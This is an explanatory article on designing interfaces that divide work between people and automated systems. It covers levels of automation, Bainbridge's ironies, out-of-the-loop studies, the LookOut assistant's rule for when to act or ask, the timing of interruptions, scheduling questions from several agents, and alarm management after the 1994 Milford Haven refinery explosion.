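# Interface design for dividing responsibility between people and automated systems

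## The problem and its terms: tasks, authority and responsibility

Machines now do part of many jobs that people once did alone. Pilots monitor an autopilot as it holds the aircraft's altitude, and hospital software searches patients' records for signs of infection while nurses look after the patients. The interface is everything a person uses to learn what the machine is doing and to control it, including displays, sounds, switches and written messages. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have investigated such interfaces since the mid-twentieth century, at first mostly in aviation and industrial plants and later in cars and software.

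A driver who follows a navigation app through an unfamiliar city shares a task with it. The app picks the route and the driver steers. The app's designers have to decide when it should give instructions, because one that comes twenty metres before the turn is useless, and drivers stop listening if they hear one every few seconds. The designers also have to make clear what the app covers. It may have data on a traffic jam but none on a street that closed this morning, and a driver who assumes it covers both will pay less attention to the signs. Finally, they have to plan for what happens when the app stops working. If the phone loses its signal in a tunnel just before a junction, the driver must find the way at once, with no map and only a vague idea of where the tunnel comes out. Designers of an interface for shared work therefore have to decide when it should interrupt the person, who is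 responsible for each part of the task, and how the person takes back control.

### Who does what

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task the machine does and which the person does. Its best-known early tool is a list that the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up in 1951 for air traffic control, comparing people and machines ability by ability. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives a version of such a list, in which people are better at recalling relevant things they learned long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly and reasoning deductively. The designer gives each function to whichever side is better at it.

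In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation to counter the idea that a function is either automated or not. Near the low end, the machine offers the person options. Further up, it carries out its own choice unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it acts without human input. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, although its inventors had never meant it to.

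Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation with four, one for each stage of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic.

In the four-stage model, the navigation app's level of automation varies by stage. The app acquires and analyses information almost wholly automatically, collecting the car's position and traffic speeds and turning those speeds into expected travel times. The decision is partly automatic, because the app selects a route but the driver can reject it. Acting is manual. A simpler app that only coloured congested streets red would be as automated in acquiring and analysing information, but would leave the decision to the driver. A single scale would show only that the first app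 is more automated than the second. The four-stage model shows that they differ at the step from analysis to decision, which some later experiments suggest matters most.

For cars, the industry went back to a single scale. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, at most | Drive |
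| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and the system constantly |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Stay available, and take over on request |
| 4 | Drives within set limits and copes with its own failures there | Nothing within those limits |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The driver's duty changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver may have their hands and feet off the controls but must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 driver can read or answer messages, as long as they can respond to a request to take over. The level applies to the feature in use, so a driver can have several different duties during one trip in the same car.

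A mode is a setting that determines what an automated system does and what it leaves to the person. Mode confusion occurs when the person is wrong about which mode is active or what it covers. It may have contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. According to the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

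Modes matter most under traded control, where either the person or the machine drives at any one time and each change needs a handover. Under shared control, both act on the steering wheel together. Which arrangement to use is still an open question for car designers, and de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate it at length in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

### Bainbridge's ironies

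*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a flaw in dividing a task by ability. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators supervise continuous production from a control room.

She argues that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever nobody has worked out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

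Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas beginners overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, which require more skill than normal running.

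Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people don't use it often. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

An operator who still remembers everything about the plant in general may know little about its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information.

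People have difficulty monitoring automated systems. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm must therefore detect problems, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can copy figures down without taking them in. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. At best, they can judge whether the results look acceptable.

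The most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and the operator then has to take over when the fault is most severe. She saw no useful role for the operator when a failure unfolds within seconds. She argued that the response in such cases has to be automatic and reliable, and that if engineers cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

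Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and on plants she knew of, not on an experiment of her own. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Her reasoning is persuasive, but it doesn't show how large these effects are or whether they appear in every kind of work.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers have since tested much of this as the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching automation, or ignoring it, detect failures late and take over badly. The usual explanation is that they have lost situation awareness, which Endsley defines as perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

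In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, and examined what happened when it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. This fits Bainbridge's account, though a correlation between awareness and decision speed does not show that one caused the other.

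*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a later experiment with different results. Thirty people worked on a dynamic control task at various levels of automation. They had better situation awareness at higher levels, but the level made almost no consistent difference to recovery after a failure.

A single experiment of this size settles little. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, which three of them wrote with another colleague. DOA stands for degree of automation. The lumberjack effect is their name for the pattern they found, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

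For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 when every step up in automation goes with a higher result, −1 when every step up goes with a lower one, and 0 when there is no consistent relation. While the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation (average tau +0.51, from 16 experiments). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, performance was lower at higher degrees of automation (−0.34, from nine). Situation awareness also fell as automation increased (−0.29, from 11), but less uniformly: five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

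These numbers measure how consistently the order holds, but not how many seconds or errors automation adds, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes and the meta-analysis counted any statistically insignificant difference as a tie.

The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared aids that only inform with aids that also select an action: +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The proposed explanation is that people keep the situation in mind when they choose their own actions, but not when they approve or receive a choice. The −0.90 deserves caution because it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) provides some independent support. In its experiment, a computer located and identified targets, and pilots who kept the final decision to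 release the weapon responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore studied the question with professional operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen their handling of faults, and it improved their situation awareness on the experimenters' measure.

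Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was in a valve, which did not close, and not in the procedure system, so the crews never lost their aid. They add that the awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. In their own ratings, the operators did report more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation.

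The point about the valve is sound, but it also limits where the lumberjack effect applies. Operators often face a fault in the plant while the automation is working properly, and more automation seems to have done no measurable harm in those cases. Wickens and colleagues concede that the evidence from complex settings is ambiguous. The trade-off has reasonable support for novices in a laboratory who face a failure of the automation itself, but whether it holds for trained crews is an open question.

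Research on driving also has gaps. *The Out of the Loop Concept* (2019), which grew out of a working group of European, North American and Japanese specialists, noted that people commonly assumed, without concrete evidence, that automation would weaken drivers' ability to intervene. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, still describe the findings on partial automation as mixed.

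People can also fail to check a machine's work even when they are awake, informed and practised. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice. This is a problem for designers, who, according to NASA's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, introduce decision aids with the explicit goal of reducing human error.

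### Responsible, but unable to act

Function allocation determines who does a task, but not who has authority over it or responsibility for the result. Authority is the power to act or to overrule others. Responsibility means having to answer for the result, whether to an employer, the people affected or a court, which will apply its own legal rules.

Suppose a delivery firm uses software to set the order of a courier's stops, and docks the courier's pay when parcels arrive late. One morning a flooded road makes the planned order unworkable. The courier can see a better one, but the software doesn't allow changes. The courier does the driving and is held responsible for the delay, but has no authority over the decision that caused it.

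An override button would solve only part of this problem. A courier who sees only the next address cannot work out a better order, and one who is warned about the flood fifty metres before the turn has no time to do so. After a year of following instructions, the courier may also no longer know the side streets. People need information, time and skill to use the power to overrule, and Bainbridge's operator has too little of all three. Bainbridge called the job "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands. According to the *Automation* chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and operators need active involvement to exercise their responsibilities.

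Bainbridge, drawing on earlier research, argues that a person must also know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will have the same problems as a human team that never agreed who does what. The division of tasks may also change from what the designer intended. She quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer assign most tasks when the load was light but overruled it much more often when the load was heavy, even though they were then least able to take on the extra work.

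## A calendar assistant that calculated when to ask: LookOut

In the late 1990s, Microsoft Research built LookOut, an assistant that read a person's email and helped them add meetings to their calendar. Eric Horvitz used LookOut in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to show how software could calculate whether an interruption is worth making. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can start a step of the work. Researchers at the time disagreed over whether to build agents that act for people or better tools that people operate themselves, and Horvitz wanted to combine the two.

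LookOut ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to look at the calendar or schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon. If the probability was in a middle range, LookOut asked the user whether to go ahead. If it was high, LookOut searched the text for a date and time without asking, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct and save. It interpreted dates relative to when the message was sent, so "tomorrow" in a message sent yesterday meant today. When it could not identify a particular hour, it displayed the relevant day, week or month and left the user to finish the scheduling.

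LookOut asked the question either in a dialog box or through an animated character that spoke and listened for a reply. If the user ignored the character, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when LookOut had estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help.

### From a probability to an action

Let p be the probability that the user has the goal of scheduling something. The goal is either present (G) or absent (X), and the system either acts (A) or does nothing (N). Each of the four combinations has a utility u, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

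EU(A) = p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,X)

EU(N) = p · u(N,G) + (1 − p) · u(N,X)

Acting is better when EU(A) is larger than EU(N), which rearranges to

p · [u(A,G) − u(N,G)] > (1 − p) · [u(N,X) − u(A,X)]

The left side is the benefit of wanted help, weighted by the chance that the user wants it. The right side is the harm of unwanted help, weighted by the chance that they don't. Solving for p gives the threshold:

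p > [u(N,X) − u(A,X)] / {[u(N,X) − u(A,X)] + [u(A,G) − u(N,G)]}

The threshold is therefore the harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If unwanted help does nine times as much harm as wanted help does good, it is 90%.

Asking (D, for dialog) is a third option with its own two utilities. It is usually better than acting wrongly but worse than acting correctly, because the user must answer before anything happens. A set of invented utilities shows the effect.

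| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The bottom row assumes that the user answers correctly and that having to answer lowers the value of either outcome by 0.2. If the user says yes, the system acts, and the value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the user says no, the system does nothing, and the value is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

The expected utilities are p for acting, 0.9 − 0.7p for doing nothing and 0.7 + 0.1p for asking. If the system could not ask, it would act when p was above 0.9/1.7, or 53%. When it can ask, doing nothing and asking are equally good at 25%, and asking and acting are equally good at 78%, so it does nothing below 25%, asks between the two thresholds, and acts above 78%. At 50%, for example, asking is worth 0.75, doing nothing 0.55 and acting 0.5.

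Suppose the user is busy, which lowers the value of asking by 0.15, whatever the answer. Asking is then worth 0.55 + 0.1p, and the band in which the system asks narrows to between 44% and 61%. If the reduction exceeds about 0.22, the system never asks, and the single threshold of 53% applies again.

As a result, at 70% the system would ask an idle user before acting but would act without asking when the user is busy. This happens because the example treats a question as more disruptive to a busy user but leaves the harm of unwanted action unchanged. Horvitz points out that unwanted action also does more harm when someone is deep in another task, which pushes the threshold for acting back up. Other circumstances lower it. On a larger screen, an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is reading, and a user in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come. A designer who adjusts for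 only one of these effects can easily make the interface worse for the people the change was meant to help.

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace them with their own or skip the utilities and set the two thresholds directly.

### Where the probabilities come from

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the user wants to schedule something for about 80% of the messages the system rates at 80%. Suppose the real share is 60%. With the utilities above, the system acts and gets an average utility of 0.6, when asking would have averaged 0.76.

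LookOut's classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns from examples to separate two kinds of text. Horvitz's group first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, but few inboxes are split so evenly. If only one message in ten is relevant, a score of 80% from the classifier corresponds to a true probability of about 31%, because odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 9. At that probability the system should ask the user, but it will act without asking if the score isn't corrected.

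LookOut's partial remedy was to keep watching whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, store the message as relevant or irrelevant, and retrain itself on a schedule the user could set. Horvitz makes a good argument for the method but offers little evidence about the assistant. He does not report how often its guesses were right or whether people scheduled meetings faster with it.

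Current systems based on large language models have the same weakness in a new form. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule closely related to Horvitz's to such models. For each question it could ask, the system generates possible answers and calculates how much knowing the answer would improve its final choice on average. It asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting a fixed penalty per question, and stops when no gain exceeds the penalty. In the calendar example at 50%, a correct answer raises the expected utility from 0.55 to 0.95. The gain of 0.4 exceeds the penalty of 0.2, so the system asks.

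The method accounts for what is at stake, unlike a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% confident". Dong and colleagues tested it partly on a guessing game in which the right animal scored 1 point and the right medical diagnosis scored 10. Across this and two other tasks, choosing flights and shopping online, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But its probabilities are estimates the language model produces when prompted, and the experimenters set the penalty for asking a question in advance. The results therefore show that the calculation helps when someone has already set that penalty.

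Reducing uncertainty counts as a gain only if it improves the final choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) criticises methods that pick the question expected to yield the most information, because the answer may have no bearing on the task. For example, an assistant booking a flight could learn a lot about a traveller's taste in films without changing the booking.

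### What an interruption costs

How much a question disrupts the user depends on when it arrives. Horvitz's group recorded how long several users read a message before they opened the calendar by hand. This time increased with the length of the message, along an S-shaped curve, and LookOut used the curve to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

Other researchers measured the disruption from interruptions more directly by interrupting people at breakpoints, the moments between one step of a task and the next. Miyata and Norman had suggested in 1986 that people keep less in mind at these moments, so an interruption should disturb them less. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where each step ended. They treated the points most viewers agreed on as the best moments to interrupt, and the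 middle of poorly defined steps as the worst.

Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarised video clips and searched the web for publications. They did each kind of task four times, once without interruption and once each with an interruption at a best, worst and random moment. Each interruption was a full-screen window showing a paragraph of news, and the student had to choose a headline for it. In document editing, for instance, the best moment was just after a correction and the worst was while the student was typing one.

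Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, and frustration was 49% higher. (The paper's introduction describes the 56% as a fall from worst to best, which would be a larger difference, but the results section describes it as a rise from best to worst.) Students also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work at the best moments. Timing did not significantly affect how long they took to do the task or how quickly they returned to it, although the log recorded only whole seconds.

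Some of the annoyance may have had little to do with mental effort, because at the worst moment in the video task, the window covered the clip that the student was supposed to be watching. Software that ignores timing would not consistently interrupt at the worst moments, so the practical comparison is between random moments and the best ones. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

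Iqbal and Bailey, in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (2005), used pupil size, which increases with mental effort, to choose when to interrupt people. In earlier experiments, they had measured it to find the boundaries between steps where effort was lowest and highest. Twelve people then planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails. They resumed work in 2.06 seconds on average after an interruption at a low-effort boundary, compared with 6.69 seconds at a high-effort boundary and 5.66 seconds at a random moment. Annoyance followed the same pattern, but the differences narrowly missed the usual 5% level of statistical significance. The low-effort boundary was often only a few seconds away from the other moments, so a short delay could avoid most of the disruption.

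Four seconds per interruption is small, but other measured effects are larger. Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions during tasks with interruptions between them. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) summarizes the study as finding that people interrupted during a task took up to 27% longer, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as much anxiety.

In Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey's studies, an experimenter watched the screen and triggered each interruption by hand. Oasis, the system that the 2010 paper describes, did this automatically. A program sent Oasis a request to notify the user, and Oasis held the notification until it detected a breakpoint of the size the program had specified. For a programmer, a small breakpoint might be switching from editing code to testing it, and a large one switching from programming to a music player. Interruptions at larger breakpoints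 had been less disruptive in earlier experiments, but waiting for a larger breakpoint delays the notification.

Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, found that their statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were poor at telling small breakpoints from large ones. Waiting for a breakpoint still reduced frustration and reaction time compared with delivering notifications immediately.

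*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day field study of 15 professional developers whose programming assistant offered help unasked, 229 times in all. The developers engaged with 52% of the offers that came at boundaries in their work, such as just after they had committed a set of changes (saved it as a finished unit). They dismissed 62% of the offers that came mid-task, such as after they had declined an edit. These percentages measure different things, and the offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the assistant proposed a review, and after a declined edit, it proposed more help with something the developer had just turned down. The study also examined a JetBrains product, and two of the paper's authors work for JetBrains.

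*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind, also found that task boundaries worked best overall. The exception was the end of a block of code. An assistant that spoke up whenever the programmer completed a block did so far too often, and people ignored about half of its signals.

This research supports the idea that waiting a little makes an interruption less disruptive. The experiments measure seconds, errors and ratings on a five-point scale. Horvitz's rule requires the harm of an interruption to be on the same scale as the benefit of a correctly scheduled meeting, so somebody still has to decide how many seconds of lost concentration a saved appointment is worth.

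### What became of the twelve principles

Horvitz used LookOut to illustrate twelve principles. Four restate the calculation: software should account for uncertainty about the user's goals, weigh benefits against drawbacks, consider the user's attention, and ask when an answer would settle an important doubt. Four others allow for errors in the calculation. The user should be able to start or stop the service directly and correct its results, a bad guess should do little harm, and the software should attempt less when it is less sure, as LookOut did when it showed a whole week instead of a specific hour. The last four call for automation that is worth having, good manners, a memory of recent exchanges, and continued learning.

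LookOut is usually contrasted with Microsoft's best-known assistant of those years, the Office Assistant, an animated paper clip that came with Office 97. When someone typed a greeting such as "Dear", it popped up to offer help with a letter. A greeting is weak evidence that someone needs help, since many people who typed "Dear" already knew how to write a letter. The offer also arrived while they were writing, which the breakpoint experiments suggest is a bad time. LookOut could appear as a cartoon character too, so the cartoon alone does not explain the difference in design. Microsoft switched the Office Assistant off by default in Office XP and left it out of Office 2007.

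Horvitz's principles are still taught and cited. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, presents the 1999 paper in course slides as the foundational framework for software that acts unprompted. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, quotes Horvitz's complaint about "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" and checks whether a model asks for crucial information missing from a request. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites the principles on uncertainty and dialog as background to a method for training assistants to ask clarifying questions without exceeding the effort a user chooses to spend.

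These newer works mostly develop the part of Horvitz's paper about when to ask. The part about limiting the harm from mistakes deserves as much attention, because it doesn't require probabilities. If the user can dismiss an offer with one gesture or undo an action with one click, a wrong guess does less harm, and the system can tolerate a badly calibrated estimate.

### Several agents and one person

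LookOut handled one message at a time, and its rule treated each question as if it were the only one. That simplification is reasonable for a calendar assistant, but it fails when one person supervises several agents, because the person can't answer one question while answering another. Developers with several coding agents and remote staff at robotaxi companies both face this problem.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information it needs for its task. For example, an agent buying parts for a company may not know the latest acceptable delivery date. It can search old orders, which may contain the date, or ask the manager, who is only sometimes available. It may also have work that does not depend on the date, such as calculating each supplier's full price. In each period the agent can search or work, but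 not both. It can do either while waiting for an answer, and it can withdraw its question if a search succeeds.

Every failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records. If r is the initial probability that it is there, and s the probability that one search finds it if so, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

q(k) = r · s · (1 − s)^k / [1 − r + r · (1 − s)^k]

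With r = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After four failures the chance is about 4%, and after five about 2%.

For a single agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy has two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. The first determines when the agent should stop searching and ask. The second determines when it should stop searching while it waits for the answer. At that stage, another search is worthwhile if

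q(k) · (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / availability) > cost of a search

Suppose the penalties are 1 for an answer, 1 for each period of delay and 0.1 for a search, and the manager is available in half of all periods. A successful search then avoids penalties of 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, so it is worth trying while its chance of success is above 3.3%. An agent waiting for an answer stops searching after the fifth failure. The first threshold, which determines when to ask, depends on the penalty for notifying the manager. If that penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 8, the agent should ask after three failures.

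In the model, having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner. Suppose the costs stay the same, notifying the manager also costs 1, and there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, where a single search would find it. An agent with no other work does better to search first, at an expected total cost of 3.10, than to ask first, at 3.30. With one period of work left, the agent does better to ask first, at 3.55, than to search first, at 3.60.

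The reason is that searching the records delays the agent's remaining work by a period, whereas the manager can answer a question while the agent keeps working. An agent with no other work loses no working time by searching. In this example, having other work raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. The saving is slight, and the agent switches to asking only when the chance of finding the answer in the records is between 42% and 52.5%. But in further calculations with repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the manager in at least 88% of the settings. Frequent questions therefore don't necessarily mean that an agent is badly designed.

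The two thresholds do not carry over to a group of agents. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated for each question separately can always put the questions in the right order. In their example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent but its answer is probably missing from them. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because the agent on task A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

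Finding the exact best policy quickly becomes impractical as tasks are added, so the paper proposes an approximation that calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. The paper also tests the approximation with language-model agents on purchasing tasks. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, its cost was on average 11.2% lower than that of a policy that ignored that the tasks share the person's time, but the test used only ten sets of tasks and the difference varied widely among them.

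In that trial, a script, not a person, answered the questions, always correctly, and the controller knew the true probabilities. In simulation, when the researchers gave the controller an availability value that was 0.2 too low, the policy that ignored sharing came closer to the optimum. Their agents also cannot act on a best guess and repair the damage later, an option LookOut took whenever its estimate was high enough.

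## Too many alarms: the Milford Haven refinery explosion

Control-room operators had to divide their attention among competing requests long before anyone supervised several software agents. A refinery has thousands of sensors, and many of them can sound an alarm at a console that one or two people watch. A 1994 accident in Wales became the standard example of what happens when too many alarms sound at once.

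On the morning of Sunday 24 July, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, including the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. While the operators tried to steady it, a valve at the outlet of one of its vessels was stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in and could not leave by the usual route. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system towards the flare, which burns off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid. A pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded early in the afternoon, about five hours after the storm.

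The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. According to its short summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control-room screens gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. An overview that compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have revealed the blockage, even though the valve's own indicator was wrong. HSE also criticised a modification the refinery had made without assessing its consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

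Most of the alarms had high priority, so the priority markings did little to help the operators choose between them. The figure usually quoted is 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, which gave the operators enough time to silence each alarm but hardly enough to read it.

### What counts as an alarm

Plants tend to accumulate alarms. *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, from EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, describes how engineers add an alarm each time they find a new way that something could fail. Each addition looks sensible, but eventually so many alarms can sound in bad conditions that they become a cause of failures themselves.

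Three documents explain how to prevent this. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, is a guide now in its fourth edition. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is the American standard, ISA-18.2. IEC (2022) is the second edition of the international standard, IEC 62682. The two standards agree partly because they share a history. According to ISA, its committee's leaders also led the work on the first international version, which the committee then used as the starting point for its 2016 revision.

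The central rule is that an alarm must require the operator to act soon. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response and leave enough time for that response before the situation gets worse. A message that requires no action may still be worth keeping, but it belongs in a log. EEMUA 191 deals separately with alerts, events and prompts for this reason.

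An alarm that follows this rule assigns responsibility. By installing it, the plant's designers state that the operator must take a particular action when it sounds and will have the means and time to do so. Without the rule, they could send every reading to the operator's screen and, after an accident, point out that the warning had been displayed.

LookOut evaluated each interruption as it arose. Alarm guidance recommends that engineers decide in advance which interruptions are justified, and that they limit the total number of alarms one person receives. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the usual benchmarks from the three documents.

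| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for a long time, such as 24 hours) | Under 5 (EEMUA: under 10) | More than 20 |
| Alarms that flick on and off | None | More than 5 |
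| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | |

The first target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. In practice, it begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, the final rate was about 25 times the flood threshold.

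Standards recommend limiting the share of alarms marked high-priority so that the label stays useful. In an undergraduate dissertation on two companies, Hills (2016) found that the share was five to six times the recommended level.

### One alarm, from proposal to decision

Rationalisation is the review in which a team of engineers and operators decides whether each alarm should exist, and records why. Suppose an engineer proposes an alarm that sounds when a storage tank is 95% full. The team first writes down the likely cause (someone has left the inlet valve open), the consequence of doing nothing (the tank overflows) and the action to take (send a colleague to close the valve by hand).

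Next, the team checks whether the alarm leaves enough time to respond. The level rises by half a percentage point a minute, so the tank would overflow ten minutes after the alarm. The operator needs about five minutes to notice the alarm and find the cause, and the colleague needs 15 to reach the valve and close it, so the alarm would come ten minutes too late. If it sounds at 85% instead, they have 30 minutes, ten more than they need. Normal filling stops at 80%, so the lower setting should not cause alarms on ordinary days.

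The team accepts the alarm at 85%. An overflow would be serious, but the operator has half an hour to respond, so the team gives the alarm medium priority. It also adds a deadband, a margin that the level must fall through before the alarm can reset. Without one, ripples could set the alarm off every few seconds while the level hovered around 85%. With a deadband of two percentage points, the alarm cannot sound again until the level has dropped below 83%.

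Other facts would have led to a different decision:

- If an automatic valve already closed the inlet reliably at 82%, the operator would have nothing to do at that point. The team would demote the message to a log entry and keep an alarm for a failure of the automatic valve.
- If another alarm already told the operator to close the same valve for the same reason, the team would remove one of the two.
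- If the tank filled at two percentage points a minute, the operator would have only seven and a half minutes from 85%, and the team could not lower the setting far enough without causing alarms during normal filling. The action would then have to be automatic. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note, includes this among its questions for a plant: do some alarms make operators take an action that should have been automated?

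Reviewing thousands of alarms this way takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing plant with acceptable figures start with its "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. It also suggests applying the proposed changes to the alarms from the past month or year to see how many would have remained.

### Whether plants meet the targets

Plants can meet the targets in normal operation, though many have not. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports on 37 operator consoles. In normal operation, about a third averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, and about another quarter averaged one or two. The remaining two-fifths or so averaged more. The target of no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset appeared hard to meet with the practices and technology of the time.

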